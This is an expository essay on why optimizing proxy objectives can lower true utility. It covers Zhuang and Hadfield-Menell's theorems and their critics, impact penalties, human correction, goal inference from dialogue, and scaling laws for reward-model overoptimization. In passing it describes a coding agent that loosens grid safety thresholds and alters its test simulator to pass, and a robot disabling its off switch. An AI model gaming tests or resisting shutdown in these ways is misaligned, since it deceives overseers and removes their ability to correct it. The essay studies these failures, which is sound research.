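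The set is compact if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; if the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and approaches zero; and if raising any attribute by one unit always increases $C$ by at least some fixed positive amount.

A robot that keeps raising some attributes forever has to keep cutting others. The attributes it raises bring less and less utility per unit of resources, while the ones it cuts were bringing more. Each transfer of resources therefore lowers total utility, and because the loss per transfer doesn't shrink to zero, enough transfers will push the total below any given level.

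The requirement for separate terms excludes the teacher's school, where the value $2\sqrt{qk}$ depends on test practice and problem-solving together. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the happiness example, the cost of a unit of $y$ shrinks towards zero as $y$ falls, which violates the third requirement, but the set is still compact.

### A recommender system that doesn't quite fit

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the squares of the four values cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer gives the system a proxy based on revenue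 and quality.

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran this example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same eventually happened whichever pair of attributes they used for the proxy. The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and quality, the robot raises each of them to about 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of 14.1. If the system started with well-being and diversity at 6 and the other two at 3, optimizing this proxy would lower the total from 18 to 14.1.

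The paper attributes the fall to Theorem 2, but the example doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. A sum of squares rises with each attribute only while the attributes are zero or above. Cutting diversity from $-1$ to $-2$ raises its square from 1 to 4, so the cut uses up resources when it should free them. If diversity could go below zero, the robot would still stop cutting it at 0, and even Theorem 1 would fail. True utility also couldn't become arbitrarily low, because it is at least $-20$ in every state that satisfies the constraint.

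The example is sound if all four floors are at 0. Theorem 1 then applies and utility does fall, but Theorem 2 adds nothing, because it depends on lowering a floor and a floor at 0 can't go any lower. A constraint such as Neth's, which rises everywhere, avoids the problem.

### How much do the assumptions do?

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in 2020 and published four reviews of it. One reviewer objected that the assumptions about everything strictly increasing were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might think the paper had shown more than it had. The reviewer restated Theorem 1 plainly: if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in the others, an optimal agent will move in that direction as far as it can.

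Stated this way, the theorem is close to its most important premise, that every unmentioned attribute uses up resources the robot could spend on its proxy. This is often true, but sometimes an unmentioned attribute helps increase the proxy. For example, a robot that maximizes a farm's harvest over many years has a reason to keep the soil healthy, even if its objective doesn't mention soil, because healthy soil makes larger harvests possible. Better soil relaxes the constraint on the harvest, so $C$ doesn't rise with every attribute, and the theorem doesn't apply.

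The assumption that $U$ rises with every attribute is easier to defend. People don't want a room to be as hot as possible, but a modeller can replace "temperature" with "closeness to a comfortable temperature", and more of that is always better. Another reviewer still called the assumption unjustified, and thought it obvious that a user could lose a great deal from an objective that covers only some attributes. A third doubted that combining a list of numbers into a single score could represent human preferences, since some goals can't be ranked against one another. That reviewer also objected that the model assumes an AI with general abilities, which no system had in 2020.

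The first reviewer asked for a simpler version with linear utility and a convex constraint, and raised the paper's score when the authors agreed to provide it. The recommender example has exactly that form, but the published theorems remained general. This may be why the paper contains an example and a theorem that don't quite match.

### Too weak and too strong

One of Neth's two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail is that it is too weak, because it doesn't by itself imply that anyone is worse off. The world that starts at (2, 2) meets the compactness condition, yet optimizing the proxy still leaves people better off there, because the floor stops the robot before it does enough damage to make them worse off. The theorem shows that the proxy would be harmful if the floor were low, but the floor may not be low.

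He also thinks it too strong, because it rules out every utility function that is bounded below. If nothing can be worse than, say, 0, then every affordable state is worth at least 0. The set for $u = 0$ therefore contains all affordable states, including those with attributes as low as you like, and it isn't compact. But there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm above that limit. Neth's example keeps the same world but passes the total through the function

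$$\sigma(x + y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which. The world that starts at (3, 3) has a utility of 0.998. If beauty can fall to $-10$, the proxy takes utility to 0.003. Compactness fails, although the robot has behaved exactly as before and people have lost almost everything they could lose.

This second objection is a problem more for the theorem as stated than for its proof, which uses compactness at one value of $u$ at a time. In the squeezed example, the set of feasible states worth at least 0.5 is the set where $x + y$ is at least 0, which is compact. So a low enough floor still guarantees a utility below 0.5, and the same holds for any other level between 0 and 1. The guarantee fails only at levels that no state can reach. Restricting the theorem to reachable levels would therefore answer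 this objection, but no similar change would answer the objection about floors.

### A well-rounded world

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness, and neither requires imagining a lower floor. *Minimal Balance* requires that every state that maximizes true utility have some unmentioned attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy leaves every unmentioned attribute at its floor, so a robot that does this can't reach the best possible state. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state has beauty at 3.32. The example in which $x$ required too many resources to be worth having doesn't satisfy it, and maximizing the proxy did no harm there.

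Failing to reach the best possible state matters less if the world still improves. The *Actual Balance* condition holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

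Actual Balance distinguishes the two cases that compactness could not. When beauty is at its minimum of 0, the best state is worth 4.25. This is less than the 6 at (3, 3), so the condition holds there and optimizing the proxy does harm. It is more than the 4 at (2, 2), so the condition fails there and optimizing the proxy helps. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might gain from publishing more papers that are each a little less significant, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being as insignificant as possible.

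The condition requires much less precision about values than compactness does. It depends only on the order of the states, so multiplying every utility by 2 or compressing them all with $\sigma$ doesn't affect whether it holds. Minimal Balance requires even less precision, since it depends only on which states are best.

Actual Balance also assumes a good deal of what it is meant to explain. If any state without beauty would be worse than today's, Theorem 1 only needs to establish that the robot will remove the beauty. Harm can also occur when Actual Balance fails. Suppose the recommender system starts with all four attributes at 4, for a total of 16, and every floor is 0. With either diversity or well-being at 0, the other three attributes could still reach a total of 17.3, so neither satisfies Actual Balance. But the robot drives both to 0, and the total falls to 14.1. To guarantee harm,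 it would be enough to require that every state with all the unmentioned attributes at their floors is worse than the present one.

Neth also distinguishes two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to, and *actual proxy loss* is the gap between the present state and the one the proxy leads to. In the happiness example, with beauty limited to 0 or above, the ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and $-0.25$, a gain, starting from (2, 2). The ideal loss is useful for deciding whether to replace the proxy. Finding out how to measure beauty would be worth doing if it reduced happiness by less than 2.4, even for people who gain from the current proxy.

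### Mentioning everything

A natural response is to put every attribute into the objective. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine a robot whose designers have done so. Its objective is what they call a *tradeoff proxy*, which rises with every attribute that people care about and is wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

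Such a robot ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, but it may end anywhere on it. For a bounded set of possible states, Cross and colleagues prove that some tradeoff proxy will reduce true utility to $\eta$ or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of $\eta$ or less. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. One proxy increases with both but still leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

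Even a crude term for a neglected attribute can limit the loss, depending on how low the attribute can fall. In the happiness example with floors of 0, the proxy $x + wy$ leads to the same state as $x$ alone if $w$ is less than $1/19$, or about 5% of the correct weight. With a floor of $-10$, a robot that gives beauty only 1% of its correct weight stops when $y$ is about $-2.3$, for a true utility of about 2, whereas one that ignores beauty pushes $y$ to $-10$, for a true utility of $-5.68$. Lowering the floor further wouldn't affect the first robot, because it has already reached the point where, under its proxy, more happiness isn't worth the beauty lost.

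Cross and colleagues also consider training that guarantees the robot's values agree with people's in nearly every state. Suppose a robot controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The robot's values could match people's exactly in the other three and still rank the crash highest. A test that tolerates disagreement about one state in four would pass this robot. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states form a continuum, any test that tolerates disagreement, however little, is too lenient. For any human values in their model, there is a robot that agrees with people almost everywhere, except in a narrow region around the worst possible state, where its approval spikes. As the robot's power to optimize increases, it will eventually find that region.

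These proofs show that harmful proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce one. They call the spike unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be good. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They considered assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the estimate could then be almost anything, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Theorem 2 is stronger in one respect, because it covers every proxy that omits an attribute.

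### The long run in a known world

Theorem 1 and Neth's conditions describe the state that the robot eventually approaches, so they don't establish when the harm begins. The robot could take a day or a thousand years to get close to that state, and if someone switched it off early, it might have done only good. Neth notes that any result about speed would need further assumptions about how the robot optimizes.

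The model also has no learning process. The robot starts with its proxy, has full knowledge of what is possible and always improves its score. A real system acquires its behaviour from training, may optimize badly and may generalize in ways we wouldn't expect from its proxy. The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth shows that the results still hold if we add some by treating each attribute as an expected value. But this doesn't cover people who care about how the risks are related, for example whether happiness and beauty would collapse at the same time.

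If people saw beauty disappearing, they could add it to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out in their basic model by limiting how many attributes a proxy can include and by fixing the proxy permanently, though they also study what happens when people can revise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites their paper as one of several in which it is unclear whether the bad outcomes are easy to avoid. Its own model is meant to show why correction can be hard, and includes uncertainty, which the earlier model lacks.

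Their example is a coding agent that manages the software for a power grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

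Marklund and colleagues measure the difficulty in bits of information. The designer writes the proxy $\hat{r}$ without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be achievable, and the agent finds out later. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which they set no higher than the value of an agent that acts without knowing anything. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. They prove that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

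$$\frac{1}{p}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to achieve on average. The number $v$ is slightly above the true reward earned by an agent that optimizes an objective unrelated to what people want. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as $v$ approaches zero. Roughly, it reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ reflects how many safe outcomes the designer has to pick out, since most of them will prove impossible.

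How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe future for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

The proof also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. But people and trained reward models constantly generalize from one case to another. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that this may help little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

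## Can limits on impact or regular human correction prevent the loss?

Limits on impact and regular human correction can both prevent the loss in theory, under demanding conditions. Limiting impact works if the robot can leave alone everything its objective doesn't mention. Correction works if a person knows what matters most at each moment and steps in before the robot has gone too far.

In the model so far, a person sets the proxy once and the robot pursues it forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a robot that holds the unmentioned attributes constant, a person who can revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals, and a combination of the two. They keep the compactness condition, under which a fixed proxy does harm once the floors are low enough. They also assume that $U$ and $C$ are smooth, that $U$ is concave and that $C$ is convex, which roughly means that each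 further gain in an attribute adds no more utility, and uses no fewer resources, than the one before.

### Leaving everything else alone

In the earlier world of happiness and beauty, $U = x + y$, $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and both floors are 0. If that world starts at (1, 4), its true utility is 5 and it uses 18 of the 20 units of resources. A robot told to maximize happiness would end at (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. If it had to keep beauty at 4, it could spend only the 2 spare units, so it would raise happiness to 2, for a utility of 6.

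Proposition 2 generalizes this. The person gives the robot the proxy

$$\tilde{U}(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U(s_{\mathcal{J}}, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}),$$

where $s_{\mathcal{J}}$ lists the attributes in the proxy and $s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}$ lists the starting values of all the others. As long as the others stay at those values, the proxy equals true utility, so every gain in one is a gain in the other. A NeurIPS reviewer called this more of a definition than a theorem.

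The gain may be small. If the world had started with all 20 units in use, the robot could not have raised happiness without cutting beauty, so it would have done nothing. Such a robot would also be hard to build, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because it has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that holding attributes constant is often the wrong goal. If a tree is growing near the robot and the proxy doesn't include its height, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree to the same height. The reviewer concluded that the remedy suits only a world in which nothing but the robot causes change, and still thought so after reading the authors' reply.

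One way to avoid the problem is to penalize differences from how the world would have been without the robot, rather than from how it was at the start. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a penalty of this kind in 2017. It gives the robot no reason to cut the tree, because the tree would have grown anyway.

### Why the worst case says to switch off at once

In the interactive version of the model, the person looks at the world at fixed intervals of length $\delta$. Each time, she can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. She can now always avoid disaster by switching the robot off before it does anything, so the question is how much good the robot can do before she does.

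If the human knows only that the robot will increase its proxy, no interval between checks is safe. Suppose she checks once a minute, and the robot raises happiness by 0.01 a minute while cutting beauty by 100 a minute. The proxy rises, but all the beauty is gone after 2.4 seconds. Checking more often doesn't help, because a robot could destroy all the beauty within any interval she chooses. By Proposition 3, the choice with the best worst case is to send the off signal immediately, for a gain of zero.

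The person is in a weaker position in this model than in the off-switch game, where the robot could announce its plan and wait for her decision. Here, she sees the robot's actions only after it has taken them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the result unsatisfying, since the robot in the proof destroys beauty for almost no gain. They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it wastes no resources. It may not move to a state if it could do at least as well on the proxy by changing some attribute less and no attribute more. It can still reduce beauty, but only when it must do so to increase happiness.

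### Putting the right things in the proxy

Whether an efficient robot's first steps help or harm depends on which attributes the proxy includes. That choice depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. At (1, 4), putting a small amount of resources into happiness adds 0.72 units of utility per unit of resources, while putting the same amount into beauty adds 0.09. Happiness is the more sensitive attribute, so moving a small amount of resources from beauty to happiness raises true utility.

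Theorem 3 covers any number of attributes. Suppose the proxy contains the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, with no tie for last place, and values them as the person does when the other attributes are held at their current levels. Then, close enough to the current state, every state the efficient robot can reach that has a higher proxy value also has a higher true utility.

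The proof relies on the gap between the two groups of attributes: a unit of resources produces more utility in a mentioned attribute than in an unmentioned one. When the robot moves resources from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one, the gain is proportional to the amount moved. Sensitivities change as the robot moves, which introduces an error, but the error is proportional to the square of the distance, so it is negligible compared with the gain for small enough steps.

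The example shows that the region has limits. If the robot moves at a constant speed of 0.1 units a day, it uses up the spare resources first and then starts exchanging beauty for happiness.

| Day (approximate) | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 25 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 52 | 4.19 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 60 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

On day 25 the two sensitivities are equal and the world is in its best possible state. After that, beauty is the more sensitive attribute, and each further exchange lowers utility. A person who checked after 30 days would find a utility of about 6.6, barely below the maximum. She could then change the proxy to beauty, and the robot would start undoing its last few days of work. If she waited 60 days, she would find the beauty gone and the world worse than when she started.

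Proposition 4 states how quickly she has to react. If the robot's speed is below $\varepsilon$, it can't move farther than $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks. As long as every state within that distance lies inside the region from Theorem 3, each interval leaves her better off, and she can repeat the process by choosing the most sensitive attributes again each time. In practice, the robot must not change the world too fast for people to react. It also must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy, a problem the off-switch game was designed to study.

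### Combining the two remedies

A designer who revises the proxy may still not reach the best state. Suppose that in the recommender example, where the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, revenue, quality and diversity are at 4 and well-being is at 7, for a total of 19. The proxy may include two attributes. The three at 4 are tied for the highest sensitivity, so no choice of two meets the condition of Theorem 3. If the designer picks revenue and quality, an efficient robot could take resources from diversity, which is just as sensitive, when it should take them from well-being.

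Proposition 5 combines the remedies to get past this. At each check, the person puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute into the proxy, and the robot holds everything else constant. The state then converges to the best one possible. The recommender gets there in three rounds:

1. The robot trades well-being for revenue until both stand at 5.83, which raises the total to 19.66.
2. It trades revenue for quality until both stand at 5, for a total of 19.83.
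3. It trades well-being for diversity until both stand at 5, for a total of 20, the maximum.

The combination also has the problems of both remedies. The robot has to keep attributes unchanged without having a description of them, and the designer has to include well-being in the proxy, even though she found it the hardest attribute to measure. The model limits how many attributes a proxy can contain but lets the designer choose any of them.

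### Who knows which attributes are sensitive?

The reviewer who brought up the growing tree had a more basic objection to Theorem 3. Finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true utility function $U$, and a person who knew $U$ could give it to the robot. It also requires knowing $C$, which describes how every attribute trades off against every other and is hard to obtain in a complex environment.

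The objection is strong, though the theorem doesn't require knowing all of $U$. When the proxy has one attribute, as in the happiness example, the person only has to judge whether a little more happiness is worth more to her than the beauty the same resources would produce. She can judge that at (1, 4) without knowing how she would feel about (4, 1). When the proxy has several attributes, she also has to know their relative values, but only near the present state.

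This doesn't help with attributes Alice hasn't thought of. The reviewer considered this a large part of the problem, because people don't know everything their utility is most sensitive to. Alice could not have ranked lava against grass before she thought of lava. If the robot's first steps destroy something she wasn't watching, the theorem provides no way to warn her. The reviewer felt the authors' reply didn't really address this point.

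The same reviewer questioned a claim that the paper identified a scenario in which interaction is *necessary*. The results show only that it is sufficient, given the other assumptions. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that some interactivity is "desirable". Interaction isn't necessary for improvement even in the model, because the robot in Proposition 2 makes people better off without any correction.

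A different reviewer fairly compared the interactive results to gradient descent, the standard method of improving a function by many small steps. Small enough steps in a good direction always improve the function, and Theorem 3 shows that this remains true when each step uses only the few most important directions. The result is useful in practice because it makes its conditions explicit: a limit on speed, frequent checks and a robot that can't block a change of objective.

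### Keeping other goals within reach

Hadfield-Menell had already worked on a way to limit impact without a list of the attributes to protect. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward specification as a game with several rounds, in which the designer writes a reward, watches the result and corrects the reward. Correction is useless if the robot has already made the right objective impossible to achieve. The robot should therefore pursue its current reward while preserving its ability to pursue others.

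The method gives the robot a set of *auxiliary reward functions* $R_1, \dots, R_N$ alongside its main reward $R$. For each of them, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the robot could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is the *attainable utility* of the action for that goal. The robot compares it with the attainable utility of a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing, and pays for any difference. In a common form of the method, which requires positive auxiliary rewards, it maximizes

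$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the robot is. In an example with invented numbers, the robot carrying boxes past a vase earns 1 for the route through the vase and 0.9 for the detour, with each route treated as a single action. There are two auxiliary rewards, each with an attainable utility of 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase cuts one of these utilities to 2, so the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $8/20 = 0.4$. The detour takes a little time and cuts both utilities to 9.5, so its penalty is $1/20 = 0.05$.

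| $\lambda$ | Through the vase | Detour | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.895 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 20 | $-7$ | $-0.1$ | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase when $\lambda$ is too low, takes the detour when it is moderate, and does no work when it is too high.

The penalty compares the robot's actions with doing nothing. The tree would grow even if the robot stood still, so the robot isn't penalized for letting it grow. The penalty also uses the absolute value of the change, so it covers increases as well as decreases. Suppose someone is about to switch the robot off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, whereas disabling the switch would keep its attainable utilities high. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the robot from disabling the switch, but a penalty on any change does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*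 (2026), which builds on the method, also notes that penalizing absolute change helps avoid incentives to preserve particular capabilities.

Surprisingly, Turner and his co-authors found that the robot behaved cautiously and still did its job even when they generated the auxiliary rewards at random, so that the rewards contained no information about what the designer wanted. A likely reason is that an irreversible change, such as breaking something, alters what the robot can achieve under many different goals, so it tends to affect even arbitrary ones.

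The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, each designed to reveal a particular incentive. They varied the settings widely and removed parts of the method one at a time. According to the abstract reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), variants of the method compared favourably with an earlier approach that penalizes a robot for making states unreachable. The researchers also proved that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, converges when used with the penalty, so the robot can learn the attainable utilities from experience.

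Gridworlds are a favourable setting because the robot can work out what it could achieve under each auxiliary reward. The penalty also protects the robot's own abilities, which are only a proxy for what people value. A recommender system could lower its users' well-being while barely changing what it could achieve under random goals, and the penalty would then be almost zero. The method also doesn't determine the right $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

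### Learning goals through conversation

Theorem 3 does not specify how a person tells the machine what she now cares about most. The Algorithmic Alignment Group has since studied the most natural way, talking to it. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that lists the person's possible goals in ordinary English and updates the probability of each as she speaks.

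The update uses Bayes' rule, with the person's words as the evidence. It requires the probability that someone with a given goal would say those words, which is hard to find. The researchers get it by prompting a language model to play a person with that goal and taking the probability the model assigns to the words. Suppose the person wants either cocoa or noodles and asks for something sweet. If the model assigns that request four times the probability when playing someone who wants cocoa as when playing someone who wants noodles, the probability of cocoa rises from 50% to 80%.

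The list also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the person asks for something refreshing, this option may explain the request better than the cocoa or noodle goals do. The assistant then uses a language model to generate new goals. This is a practical way to address a limitation of inverse reward design, which can't infer an objective that isn't among its candidates.

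In a separate test of the inference step, the system had to pick out a rephrasing of a multiple-choice question's correct answer from 20 candidates, which is much easier than working out what a hesitant person wants. Using Llama 3 8B, a small open model, it succeeded 94.4% of the time, or 93.2% when the list included the Unspecified Goal. The larger 70B model did worse, at 88.3% and 86.4%.

The full assistant shopped for groceries for ten simulated people and did household tasks for five more in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. It clearly beat a version that replaced the probabilities with simple prompts. But human raters saw no significant improvement over a version that kept no list of goals and read the whole conversation instead. Ratings by a language model showed an improvement in the grocery task but not in the household one.

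### Goals that change during the task

In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) formally modeled this kind of assistant. In the original assistance game, the person has one fixed objective from a set that the designer specifies in advance. In an open-universe game, the state of the world includes an unknown number of goals, which can change at every step. The reward is the number of current goals that are satisfied. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for 12 people and then add that she wants no dairy. Once an item is in the cart, getting it is no longer a goal.

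Their algorithm, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), repeats three steps. A language model proposes new sets of goals after each stretch of conversation, then the system removes unlikely sets and ranks the rest so that it can choose between acting and asking another question. One version asks a model which set is most likely. The other asks the model to compare a sample of 30% of the possible pairs of sets. A win adds 2 to a set's win score. A tie adds 1 to both sets' win scores if both are likely, or to both sets' loss scores if both are unlikely.

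The system then estimates each set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. It acts on a set only if the mean is at least 85% and the variance is at most 2%. Both scores start at 1, so a set with two wins and no losses has a mean of $5/6$, or 83%, and the assistant keeps asking. A third win raises the mean to $7/8$, or 87.5%, with a variance of 1.2%, so the assistant may act.

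Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that reads the full conversation and keeps no explicit goals. They simulated ten shoppers and four people who wanted help at home. The table gives average scores, as percentages, from the runs that human raters and a language model both rated.

| Method | Groceries, human raters | Groceries, model rater | Household, human raters | Household, model rater |
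|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| GOOD, simple prompts | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |

Unlike in 2024, human raters preferred the assistant with explicit goals in both settings. The gain was largest in the household tasks, where the assistant without goals often asked questions at great length, repeated useless actions and sometimes got stuck. GOOD was slower, though. With GPT-4.1-mini, a household task took about 14 minutes with pairwise comparisons, compared with 4 for the baseline. GOOD also didn't always do better. With the reasoning model o4-mini, the simple-prompt version scored 78.3% on groceries, the same as the baseline, and took 43 minutes.

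The researchers report correlations between human and model ratings of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for household tasks. These figures match the correlations between the three averages in each pair of columns, so each appears to rest on three data points. Human and model ratings differed considerably on the household tasks, where people rated the two versions of GOOD about equally but the model's ratings of them differed by almost 28 points.

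A later version of the paper, retitled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, adds programming tasks and a baseline that works from a summary of the conversation. Its scoring shows how easily a proxy for good assistance can go wrong. For a shopper with a nut allergy, avoiding forbidden ingredients accounts for only 30% of the cart's score, and a cart with one forbidden item still gets 3 out of 10 on that part. A cart with everything she needs plus a bag of peanuts would score 8 out of 10 overall. The researchers also have a model rate how interpretable each assistant is and tell it to treat a lack of explicit goals as a failure, which puts the baselines at a disadvantage from the start.

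Unlike a long conversation history, a list of goals in plain English gives a person something to inspect and correct. But the experiments don't test whether people would use it that way. A language model plays the person throughout, working from a written profile of what she wants, so the simulated person never discovers partway through that she cares about something she hadn't considered. Ma and colleagues leave it to future work to run experiments in which real people correct the inferred goals.

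## Do real AI systems fail in the way the theory predicts?

As the theory predicts, the true value that real AI systems produce often rises and then falls as they optimize a proxy. But the theory's explanation, that the system takes resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out, fits only some of these cases. In others, the system exploits a faulty grader or produces outputs so unusual that the grader misjudges them.

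### A gold standard for measuring the fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell saw the curve in a toy recommender system. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models at OpenAI. Tracing the curve requires the true value of many answers, and human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score, the "gold" reward, as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons.

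They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers and is zero when those probabilities match. For best-of-n sampling, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

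If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n sampling reaches its peak gain of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would return to zero at $d = 5$, but that would take about 200 billion answers, so the method usually optimizes too weakly to erase the gain.

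Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold rewards, though proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing the KL divergence during training, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the best trade-off between distance and gold reward. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

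The curve also appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper measures true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from the dataset. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

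### How much does more data help?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment to see how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

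The peak gold reward rose in a nearly straight line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A straight line in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and statistical tests could not distinguish the two for that proxy. Both fits imply that the returns to increasing $M$ diminish very quickly.

Their theory gives a reason. If $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the limit on KL divergence and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

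$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Optimizing far beyond the point where $K$ equals the logarithm can't raise that limit, but it gives the system more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues selected from answers a model had already written, or gave some of those answers more weight, instead of training a language model against their proxies. Like Gao and colleagues, they had no human judges.

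### One curve, several possible causes

Gao and colleagues noticed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments produced curves very similar to their own. The similarity is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because other mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

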